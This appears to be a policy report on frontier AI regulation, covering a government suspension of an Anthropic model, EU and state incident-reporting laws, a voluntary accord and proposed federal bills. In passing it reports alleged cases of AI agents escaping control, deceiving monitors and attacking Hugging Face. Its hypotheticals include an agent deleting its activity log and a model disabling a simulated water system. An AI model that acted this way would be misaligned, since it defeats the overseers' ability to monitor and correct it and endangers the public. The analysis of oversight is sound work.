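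Anthropic has since begun drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It would score a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attack still needs, and how easily someone could find the technique. On Anthropic's account, Amazon's discovery would score low on how far it goes beyond existing tools, while officials who believed it had unlocked all the model's cyber abilities would score it high on the range of attacks it helps with. They would still have disagreed, but about claims that CAISI could test. The government should set its own scale, because a developer has an obvious interest in which jailbreaks count as minor.

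It was also unclear who could decide. Before the release, Anthropic had dealt with the Treasury, the Commerce Department, two White House offices and several national security agencies. About half a dozen senior officials joined the calls on June 12. If one named official had approved Fable 5, that official could still have reopened the decision when Amazon reported the jailbreak, but would have had to say what had changed. OpenAI had the same difficulty. Quartz (2026) reports that Altman dealt with Lutnick, Bessent and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross.

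Only the company faced a deadline. A source familiar with Anthropic says officials gave it 90 minutes to pull Fable 5, whereas Lutnick's restrictions applied "until further notice". If officials believed that attackers were about to use the model, their decision to act without waiting for a hearing is easy to defend. But that defense gets weaker once the model is offline. A rule could have let the government act at once and then required it to justify the suspension within, say, a week.

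Lutnick's letter gave no reasons, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), and Anthropic said the same day that it had received only verbal evidence. Six days later, in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), four members of Congress from both parties asked what evidence the department had, whether unrestricted models could do the same things, who would decide on restoring access, and by what criteria. The department could have put sensitive evidence in a classified letter to Anthropic and published a short summary. Without reasons, Anthropic's engineers had to find out in meetings what they needed to fix, and other developers could not tell whether their own models had the same problem.

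No independent official had to review the decision. Kessler said that letters like Lutnick's, unlike license applications, do not need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments. Anthropic could apply for a license, but without published criteria it could not know how to qualify. In practice it negotiated with the department that had issued the order. Even when Lutnick restored some access to Mythos 5, he reserved the right to change the list of approved users "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

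A company in that position has a strong incentive to offer concessions. When Fable 5 came back, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to major models and their safeguards, staff to work with government testers, and a large allocation of computing power. These could all improve testing. OpenAI's talks also seem to have produced changes, judging by Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026). But outsiders cannot tell which of these steps reduced a real danger and which were just concessions made to get a product back on sale.

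Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned at the time that the order might make laboratories less open with the government. So far the leading companies have kept submitting models, including OpenAI's Astra in September. That is only weak evidence against his warning, because a developer that fears an order like Lutnick's can submit its model on time and still keep quiet about its engineers' doubts.

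## Legal duties that begin at the threshold

A developer that works with officials by agreement can choose what to leave out. Once a statute covers the developer, it must document, publish or report specified information by set deadlines, and it breaks the law if it misleads people about that information. The EU's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025 and California's since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. So does Illinois's SB 315, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), although two of its main duties start a year later.

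The three state laws share most of their wording. They deal with catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains that the AI Act covers similar dangers and adds harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

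Article 55 of the AI Act requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to evaluate it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Code of Practice turns these duties into detailed commitments. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign.

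### The safety framework

A large frontier developer in California must write, publish and follow a safety framework. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the statute in a database of AI laws, lists ten subjects the framework must cover. They include how the company decides that a model could be dangerous, how it responds, how it uses outside assessors, and how it reviews its safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively itself. The company must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

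New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has an almost identical list, but it requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it handles each subject. In Illinois, the framework duty begins on January 1, 2028.

A supervisor can use the framework to hold a company to its commitments. If Alder, the imaginary large laboratory, has promised to have outsiders test any model that might help a beginner make a biological weapon, an official can ask who tested the latest one. But the framework won't show how managers decided a borderline case, and the company may redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. SB 53 doesn't give California's officials a right to see that text, so they would need another power, such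 as a subpoena.

Signatories of the EU's Code give the AI Office their unredacted framework and publish a summary only if this is needed to deal with the risks. European officials therefore see more than California's do, although less information may reach the European public than the public in California.

### Reports on released models

Every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. A small developer need only give basic product information, such as the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions, and a way to contact the company. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the role of outside evaluators, and any other steps it took to follow its framework. A system card can serve as the report. Illinois also requires the summaries in a machine-readable format, so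 that outsiders can check claims more easily.

These reports give officials the developer's conclusions but little of the evidence behind them. The laws require developers to report "the extent to which" outsiders took part, without specifying whether that includes the time they had. The three-day limit was one of the most important facts about Apollo's tests of Astra. The developer can also publish on the day of release, when it is too late for an official to suggest another test. Signatories of the EU's Code send the AI Office a much fuller model report, but it too is normally due only by the time the model reaches the market.

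### Models used inside the company

The state laws define deployment as making a model available to a third party, so a model that only the developer's own staff use does not need a public report. Instead, large developers send officials a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. In California, the developer can set a different reasonable schedule by telling the state in writing, but in New York the state has to agree to the change.

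This is the only regular information state officials get about unreleased models, and it depends on what the developer has already understood. An honest summary from OpenAI at the end of June 2026 might not have mentioned its agents' unauthorized traffic, which its engineers had seen but not yet understood. None of the three state laws gives officials a routine right to read the logs or talk to the engineers.

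### What counts as an incident

All three states require developers to report "critical safety incidents", and all three define them narrowly. There are four kinds:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or copies them without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury
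- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

If a foreign government copied Alder's weights and nobody had been hurt yet, Alder would not have to report the theft to any of the three states. That is hard to justify, because officials could do the most to limit the damage before the thieves used the model. SB 53's whistleblower provisions use a wider definition, which includes unauthorized access to weights that leads to property damage or loss. The EU's Code requires signatories to report the theft of weights as a serious cybersecurity breach.

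The attack on Hugging Face is a harder case. Nobody reported injuries, so it would probably count under the state definitions only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls. California's attorney general alleges that OpenAI's models concealed misbehavior and tried to deceive monitors, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Outsiders cannot look up whether OpenAI filed a report under SB 53 because such reports are exempt from California's public records law.

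An initial report gives the date, the reason the incident qualifies and a short, plain description. The developer may add to it later but doesn't have to. The public gets only annual summaries with the names removed, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. Because there are so few large developers, officials may have to keep these summaries vague to avoid identifying anyone.

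### Security, whistleblowers and audits

The state laws require a large developer to describe how it secures unreleased model weights and then do what it has described, but they set no minimum standard for that security. Officials learn which precautions the company claims to take, minus anything it redacts for security reasons, but not whether a skilled thief could get past them. The AI Act goes further by requiring adequate protection for both the model and the hardware it runs on, so the AI Office can tell a company that its security is not good enough.

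SB 53 also protects employees, who may know things that the documents leave out. A developer may not silence or punish a covered employee who has reasonable cause to believe that the company is breaking the law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. The employee can go to the attorney general, a federal authority or a superior. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, give monthly updates to whoever made the report, and tell directors and officers who are not accused in them about the reports every quarter. If an employee shows in court that the disclosure contributed to retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the disclosure.

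These protections are strong but cover only the few employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That probably excludes a network engineer who notices strange traffic, though she could still rely on California's general whistleblower law if she reported a violation. Illinois has similar protections, while New York's RAISE Act has none of its own. In the EU, anyone can report suspected violations through tools that the AI Office launched in August, including one for whistleblowers (The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*).

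Only Illinois requires an independent audit. Latham & Watkins say California and New York have no equivalent duty. From January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies, a large developer must hire an auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may restrict reading to its premises and limit note-taking. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any deviations and recommend improvements. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

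For the first time, an outside auditor will have a legal duty to compare a developer's framework with what the developer does. But the audit covers only the section of the law on frameworks, model reports and internal-use summaries. Incident reporting is in a different section, so an auditor could find that the developer had followed its own incident procedures without having to check whether it told the state in time. The text passed by the Illinois General Assembly also lets the developer redact the copy of the audit report it gives officials on request.

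New York and Illinois add a smaller duty that should be useful in practice. A large developer must file a statement naming its main owners and three people whom officials can contact, and can face a penalty of $1,000 a day if it fails to file. It must also pay its share of the cost of administering the law.

### One incident under four regimes

Suppose Alder sells its models in all four places and has signed the EU's Code. At 9 a.m. on Monday, March 6, 2028, an engineer notices that a coding agent Alder uses internally has deleted part of its activity log. She suspects a bug. At 9 a.m. on Tuesday, a company that runs software for ordering medicines calls to say that someone is attacking it from Alder's servers. Hospitals in Chicago and Lyon have missed doses, and two patients are seriously ill. Alder's engineers confirm that the agent is responsible. The agent runs on a model that Alder also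 sells.

In the American states this is a loss of control that caused bodily injury. In the EU it is a serious incident, and the Code, as published in July 2025, sets reporting deadlines by type of harm: two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health. Alder's deadline is five days if the hospitals can restore the service. For a developer that had not signed the Code, the only deadline would be the AI Act's "without undue delay".

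| Where | Whom Alder must tell | Deadline | Last moment in this example | Maximum penalty for silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three states, if the danger is imminent | A suitable authority, such as the police | 24 hours | Wednesday, March 8, 9 a.m. | As for each state below |
| New York | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Friday, March 10, 9 a.m. | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
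| Illinois | The state's emergency management agency and its attorney general | 72 hours | Friday, March 10, 9 a.m. | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| EU | The AI Office | Five days, under the Code | Sunday, March 12 | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| California | The Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | Wednesday, March 22 | $1 million per violation |

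*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls New York's 72 hours a marked departure from California's 15 days. The periods also start at different points. In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours begin once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so Alder can't gain time by putting off a formal conclusion. If a court decided that the deleted log was enough to support that belief, the deadline would move to Thursday morning. California counts from when the developer discovers the incident, which leaves more room to argue about when the period began.

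By Friday, New York and Illinois should each have a short description of the incident. California might receive nothing for another 12 days, unless another state passed the report on. Alder would owe the AI Office updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. It might owe the American states only the first report, although New York's office can write rules that require further information. None of the three state laws requires Alder to inform the hospitals or the public. If nobody talked to a journalist, the public might first hear of the case in January 2029, in annual summaries that don't name Alder.

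If Alder told nobody, and these were its first violations, the three states could together fine it up to $3 million for failing to report. Alder's revenue is $12 billion a year, so it earns that in a little over two hours. The EU could fine it up to $360 million. The state fines could grow if Alder also broke its own framework or published misleading statements, since those are separate violations, but they would still be too small to deter a company of this size by themselves. Bad publicity and lawsuits from the patients would probably worry Alder more.

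A frontier developer with less than $500 million in revenue would have the same duty to report the incident to the states, but all three laws penalize only large developers for failing to report.

### Frameworks that developers write themselves

The main criticism of these laws is that they require developers to keep their commitments but don't require any specific ones. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to adequately address the risks. It adds that each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its own commitments in the past two years, with no outside standard to prevent this.

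The laws may encourage developers to make vague promises. Suppose Alder promises that two outside organizations will test every model for 30 days, while a competitor promises "appropriate external testing". If each gives only one organization a week to test a model, Alder has broken the law and its competitor probably hasn't, so Alder has a reason to make its promise vaguer the next year. Alder could also weaken the framework, release a model under the new version and publish the change afterwards, provided it did so within 30 days.

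Whether a developer has violated SB 53 can depend on the wording of its own framework. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards against misaligned behavior that its framework required for models with high cyber capability. OpenAI denied this, saying that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were required only if the model could also act autonomously over long periods. Only the attorney general can sue over such a violation, so the Midas Project cannot take the dispute to court itself.

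ARI's claim is too strong for the EU. The AI Act requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks, and the AI Office can decide that a provider has not done enough. But the Code lets each signatory decide how much risk to propose as acceptable and justify its answer, so European developers also propose the standard they must meet.

Supporters of the American laws reply that disclosure has to come first. According to SB 53's findings, the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but not all of them reported consistently or fully enough. A legislature that fixed safety standards in 2025 would have had little evidence about which ones worked. Once every large developer has to publish, officials can compare the frameworks and turn the better practices into rules. SB 53 prepares for this by requiring developers to explain how they incorporate national and international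 standards. If CAISI published a good standard for securing weights, each company would have to address it.

Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, describes the state laws as a progression in which California established disclosure requirements, New York showed that another state could adopt the same approach, and Illinois added independent verification. Lehane is OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, and the company has an interest in other states copying these laws instead of writing stricter ones. He also wants states to leave highly technical reviews to federal experts.

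The reply defends SB 53 well as a first law but is less convincing about what happens next. An Illinois auditor will check whether a company followed its framework but does not have to judge whether the framework was any good. New York's new office can demand more reporting, but its power to write rules doesn't clearly extend to setting a safe level of risk. None of the three laws sets a deadline for turning the disclosures into standards.

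The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, objected that SB 53 made developers spend time and money on "hypothetical risks" instead of demonstrable harms, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025). The attack on Hugging Face has weakened that objection, at least for cyberattacks.

### Enforcement so far

The EU's AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order changes, restrict a model's availability in the EU and impose fines. It made its first formal requests for information later that month, on August 24 according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on August 29 according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

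One set of requests covered security, independent external evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The Commission has not named the recipients, but its executive vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, reportedly confirmed that they included some of the most advanced developers. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published the required summary of their training data nor joined informal talks with the AI Office. A company that ignores a request or gives misleading answers risks the full fine of €15 million or 3% of turnover.

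The publicly reported steps have not gone beyond requests. The European Commission calls technical discussions with providers its "first tool of choice", and bank supervisors start with a conversation too. This makes sense while officials are still learning, but outsiders cannot tell a productive discussion from a lenient one. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups that urged the Commission to use its powers early, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years.

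The attack on Hugging Face had already embarrassed the EU. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company's blog post. The duty to report serious incidents was in force by then, but the AI Office could not yet punish breaches.

In the United States, the most important case so far relies on older laws. On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the same attack, calling it "entirely foreseeable" (Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026)). His office announced claims that OpenAI created a public nuisance and violated the state's Unfair Competition Law. Lecher's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) describes that law as a ban on unfair, unlawful or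 fraudulent business practices.

The older laws give Bonta remedies that SB 53 lacks. SB 53 allows only a fine for breaches of its safety and reporting duties. In this case he wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones. He is also seeking $2,500 from each of the two defendants for every violation. That is far less per violation than SB 53 allows, but the total could be large if the court counts many violations.

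The case also shows how much a developer can leave out of its public reports. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* says that, according to the complaint, OpenAI publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents but told investigators there had been more than 80. Most may not have been successful attacks, and many may fall outside SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident. In one alleged incident on September 20, OpenAI's systems detected within minutes that an agent had escaped, but the training run continued for two more hours before staff stepped in.

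Even a subpoena has not settled what happened, and no court has yet tested either side's account. California Attorney General Rob Bonta's complaint accuses OpenAI of answering the subpoena with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. OpenAI says it has published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with Bonta's office. It also says the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has found.

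## Choosing between voluntary agreement and statute

California had to sue OpenAI under laws that predate frontier AI, and the federal government has no statute written for frontier developers. Federal officials depend mostly on agreements that either side can abandon. Some people in Washington prefer such agreements because a law takes years to pass and is hard to change. Others want Congress to make the companies' promises binding and to decide who may stop a dangerous release.

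### The September accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a two-page Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, or White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Free Press Journal's *Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* quotes the agreement's four layers of control. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and behavior during training and deployment, and makes sure they do not hack into other systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that problems get fixed. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls. An independent committee of the company's board oversees all of this and receives everyone's reports.

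Under the accord, the engineers' monitoring should detect the two test runs, out of 400, in which the model switched off its activity log. The internal team should make sure somebody investigates, and the auditor and the board committee may hear about it later, but nobody is required to tell the government.

The accord also contains no penalties. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements, and that Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

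On December 3, administration officials and the companies set a timetable, according to CNA (2026). By December 31, the companies are to form their internal teams, hire their auditors and announce how they will put controls in place. By January 31, 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they "will aim" to have their board committees meet. The auditors could therefore start work a month before they have any standards to audit against. Because the companies write the standards themselves, an auditor could also truthfully report that weak controls were working as intended.

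### Enforcing a promise as consumer protection

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. If a company makes a public promise and breaks it, the FTC can argue that the company deceived its customers. *Those AI commitments from the tech companies aren't just voluntary* made this argument about similar pledges to the Biden administration, and the Cato Institute thinks the same argument could apply to the accord.

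The argument works best for promises that are easy to check. If Alder, the imaginary large laboratory, told customers that an outside auditor had examined its controls when it had never hired one, the FTC would have a strong case. Proving that Alder's controls were not "robust" would be much harder, since the accord doesn't define the word. The International Center for Law & Economics points out that deception ordinarily requires a material claim, omission or promise that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers. A hospital might well choose Alder's model because Alder promised that the model would not break into other computers, but few customers will choose a model because of who reports to a board committee, even if that committee matters a great deal to public safety.

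The FTC also has to choose to bring the case. In December 2025, its only two commissioners voted to cancel an earlier order against Rytr, whose AI tool could write fake customer reviews. According to the law firm Mintz (2026), they found that Rytr had not broken the law and that the order did not fit the White House's AI Action Plan. Companies face little risk of this kind of enforcement while the administration favors self-regulation, but a later administration could use it unexpectedly.

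### What each side gains and risks

The best argument for voluntary terms is that they can take effect sooner than a statute. The companies have promised to hire auditors within about three months of signing. Even if Congress had passed the FRONTIER Act on the day its sponsors introduced it in July 2026, large developers would have had until July 2027 to hire an auditor. The largest might not have needed a government-licensed verifier until 2028.

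Voluntary terms are also easy to change. The Cato Institute likes that companies can choose an auditor without waiting for the government to license one, and can adapt their controls as models change. Companies may also be more candid under voluntary terms, because an engineer who tells officials about a strange test result isn't giving them evidence of a violation. But a statute can protect candor too. ARI proposes never penalizing a developer for a truthful disclosure alone, and protecting developers that correct their own filing errors in good faith.

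However, a company can leave a voluntary agreement whenever the terms become too burdensome. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that one company going back on its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). His own company shows how hard it is to act alone. Amodei wants a law that makes developers wait 60 to 90 days before they use a more capable model to help improve future ones, but Anthropic plans to try a wait of only 14 days. A longer wait would presumably put it further behind competitors that don't wait at all. The Cato Institute concedes that a new laboratory might never sign the accord.

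The accord constrains the government even less than it constrains the companies, because it gives the government no duties. The Cato Institute asks whether a good audit would protect a company from legal action, and whether officials could still use export controls as they did against Anthropic in June. Nothing in the accord prevents this, so Alder could pass every audit and still receive a letter like the one that took Fable 5 offline. A statute could limit officials as well as companies, which is a reason for developers to want one.

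The accord is worth having while Congress decides, since it may produce audits that would not otherwise happen for another year. It is a poor permanent arrangement because every party kept the right to withdraw, which is also why it was quick to agree on.

### Six proposals for a federal law

OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI*, published in early June 2026, proposes building a federal framework on the three state laws and strengthening CAISI. Once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, the most capable models would have to go through a CAISI evaluation before public release. Large developers would also hire a private auditor every year, and CAISI would certify other organizations to carry out technical assessments. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, questions the need for a new private industry because there are only about five frontier laboratories,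 and government staff might be able to assess them sooner and more independently.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft on June 4. Large developers would have to hire licensed auditors every six months and give them full access to records, staff and systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Each violation could cost $1 million per day. The draft would also give CAISI a permanent legal basis and, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*, authorize $100 million a year for three years. The transparency and audit duties would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them.

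Seven weeks later, the draft's six backers introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). Unlike the state laws, the bill would have a new Under Secretary of Commerce set minimum requirements for safety frameworks. Large developers would have to hire an auditor every year to check that they followed their frameworks. The largest would also have to hire a licensed verifier to judge, at least every six months, whether their safeguards were good enough.

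The bill in the U.S. House of Representatives defines "good enough" oddly, requiring that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a verifier expects a model to bring $20 billion in benefits but sees some chance that it causes a $1 trillion disaster. If she simply compares expected values, the model passes as long as she puts that chance below 2%. Most people would not accept even a 1% chance of such a disaster, and no verifier can estimate the chance precisely.

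ARI's blueprint gives the government much more of the work. A regulator would set standards that could never drop below the level of safety already required. Government teams would test models and inspect companies, with a standing team for each developer modeled on the Federal Reserve's. Private verifiers would come in only if enough good ones existed, and ARI describes the handover in three phases:

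- In phase one, the government conducts every examination.
- In phase two, the government and one accredited verifier, chosen by the developer, both examine each area of risk.
- In phase three, two accredited verifiers examine each area. The developer chooses one and the government assigns the other.

The government would keep doing a share of the examinations in every phase, so that its staff could still tell good work from bad. It would also always decide whether a framework was adequate, while verifiers could check only whether the developer had followed it. This approach would be slower and more expensive than licensing private firms at the outset, but if no competent firms appeared, the government would continue doing the examinations itself.

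CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that Anthropic's draft bill would require developers to test their models, publish findings and pay for periodic evaluations by organizations registered with the Commerce Department. The fee could not depend on the result.

On November 30, Amodei published an outline of a broader plan, with few of the details a court would need. It would require risk assessments for internal training and use as well as for release, tests by government agencies or licensed outsiders, and evaluators inside each company with nearly the same access as employees. It would also impose the waiting period of 60 to 90 days and let the government block training or deployment when a model's abilities exceed its safeguards.

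| Proposal | Testing before release | Who verifies | Who may stop a release | State frontier laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September accord | By the developer | An auditor the company chooses | Nobody gains a new power | Stay in force |
| OpenAI's blueprint | By CAISI, once it has the capacity | Private auditors and CAISI-certified assessors | Nobody; CAISI recommends | Overridden on the same risks |
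| Great American AI Act draft | By the developer, which publishes the results | Licensed auditors | Relies on fines | Overridden for three years |
| FRONTIER Act | By the developer, which publishes the results | Auditors, plus licensed verifiers for the largest developers | The Commerce Secretary | Overridden on disclosure, audits and incident reports |
| ARI's blueprint | By the government at first | The government, later with accredited verifiers | Senior officials for 72 hours, then a court | Overridden only where federal law protects as well |
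| Anthropic's draft bill | By the developer | Registered evaluators | A federal judge, if Commerce asks | Some overridden |
| Amodei's plan | By agencies or licensed outsiders | Evaluators inside each company | The government | Free to go further |

A serious weakness of OpenAI's plan for testing before release is that the developer may release a model without penalty if CAISI misses its deadline for any reason, including a lack of staff. Suppose CAISI can evaluate three models a month and five developers each submit one. Two models could be released untested, in a month when testing is most needed. Khan suggests giving CAISI a limited extension instead, which would remove most of the problem without letting officials delay a model indefinitely.

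Under the FRONTIER Act, licensed verifiers would assess the largest developers continuously. If a verifier decided that a new capability or a changed model had invalidated its earlier findings, it would have seven days to tell the Under Secretary. But the bill would not make the developer wait for that report before releasing a model. If the verifier reached its conclusion on the day Alder released a much stronger model, the warning could arrive a week after the release.

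The bill would also protect licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, unless they were guilty of willful misconduct. This might persuade firms to enter a business in which one mistake could bankrupt them. ARI would allow some protection while government examiners were checking the same things, but not once the public depended on the verifier's work. ARI's position is stronger, because a verifier that is paid by the developer and can't be sued for carelessness has little to lose by being careless, apart from its license.

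### Who may stop a release

Under OpenAI's blueprint, the developer always makes the final decision. It would have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response, and it could still face liability if the model caused severe harm. Khan sees value in not having a single government censor between a company and its customers, but points out that paying damages after a catastrophe doesn't undo it.

ARI proposes letting a few senior officials, named in the statute, immediately halt the development, internal use or release of a model, or recall one already in use. Their order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. In that case, the order would stay in effect during an expedited review, but would lapse if the court did not rule within a fixed period. To uphold the order, the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. ARI does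 not specify the length of the fixed period, which matters because if it were three months, officials could keep a model off the market for up to that long by filing a weak case within 72 hours.

Under Anthropic's draft, suspending a model would require an order from a federal judge in Washington, at the Commerce Department's request. The model must pose a foreseeable and imminent risk of a disaster that leaves over 50 people dead or badly hurt, or does damage worth over $1 billion. The danger must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. No other federal agency could suspend a model. In June, Anthropic had proposed a broader power that would let an agency block or withdraw models that posed an unacceptable risk, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Between the two proposals, Anthropic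 had seen what a Commerce Department official could do without a court order.

The FRONTIER Act uses similar figures but gives the power to the Commerce Secretary. After making a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary could issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. Alder could ask for a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, but the Secretary would also appoint the hearing officer or decide the case personally. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it on new findings. Until there was a final order, courts could review a provisional one only on constitutional grounds. Defying an order could carry a penalty of $10 million per violation per day, and a person who did so willfully could face up to ten years in prison.

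The controls Lutnick imposed on Anthropic in June 2026 show how these powers might have worked. His letter reached the company at 5:21 p.m. on June 12. Under ARI's rule, the controls would have ended at the same time on June 15 unless the government had gone to court. The FRONTIER Act would have required him to state the basis for the order and the conditions for lifting it, and to send Congress a copy within three days. That would have answered most of the complaints about missing reasons. But Anthropic could not have brought an ordinary court challenge until he issued a final order, and since the controls lasted only 18 days, he could have lifted them without ever issuing one.

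The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That is a valuable protection, though an official could try to avoid it by citing another reason for the restriction, such as keeping a model away from foreign users.

### One case under each power

Suppose a developer, Alder, plans to release a model at 9 a.m. on a Monday. Evaluators finish their report at 5 p.m. on the Friday before. They had asked the model to look for flaws in the software of a simulated city water system, and in three of 50 runs it took control of the system and turned off water purification. They estimate that a similar attack on a real city could cause $400 million in damage and make 30 people seriously ill. Alder thinks the simulation made the attack too easy and wants to go ahead with the release.

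Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI could recommend a delay or a new filter, but Alder could still release the model on Monday. Water companies would at least learn of the danger from the published findings.

Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce could not get a suspension, because the expected harm is too small on both measures. If the estimate were $1.5 billion, the evaluators would have 72 hours to notify Commerce, so they could wait until 5 p.m. on Monday, eight hours after the release. If they called on Friday evening, Commerce could go to a judge over the weekend. Alder's lawyers would reply that the risk was not imminent, since nobody was known to be planning an attack.

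Under ARI's blueprint, an official could stop the release on Friday evening under either estimate, as long as a court was likely to consider 30 serious illnesses severe harm. The government would then have until Monday evening to file its case. It might well lose, because three runs in a simulation are weak evidence that a real attack is close. If it lost, Alder would release its model late, after a judge had heard both sides.

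The FRONTIER Act would not cover the smaller estimate either. At $1.5 billion, the Secretary could act on Friday without a judge and keep the model off the market into July.

ARI's approach handles this case best because it lets officials act on weak evidence for a short time but requires better evidence for a longer suspension. If a delay cut Alder's revenue of $12 billion a year by a tenth while it lasted, 72 hours would cost the company about $10 million and 45 days about $150 million. A high bar makes sense for the longer suspension but is too strict for the first three days, since even a model that was about to help someone kill 40 people might fall below it.

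Under Amodei's November plan, the government could block Alder's model without estimating damage if the model had passed a set level of hacking ability and Alder's safeguards had not improved to match. This would avoid arguments about what is imminent, but somebody would have to set the levels.

### Whether federal law should override the states

Supporters of a federal law often want it to replace state laws on the same subject (preemption). The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte promotes the FRONTIER Act as a single, clear national standard. Representative Erin Houchin, another sponsor, warns of a patchwork of 50 different state laws. So far only three states have laws on frontier developers, and most of their wording is the same, but more states could follow. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) expect in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that states may move faster than Congress after the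 Democrats took full control of six more of them.

Earlier attempts to override the states went badly. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a White House effort to displace state AI laws (Tech Policy Press, *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, 2026). That December, Trump ordered the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband funding from states with AI laws it considered onerous.

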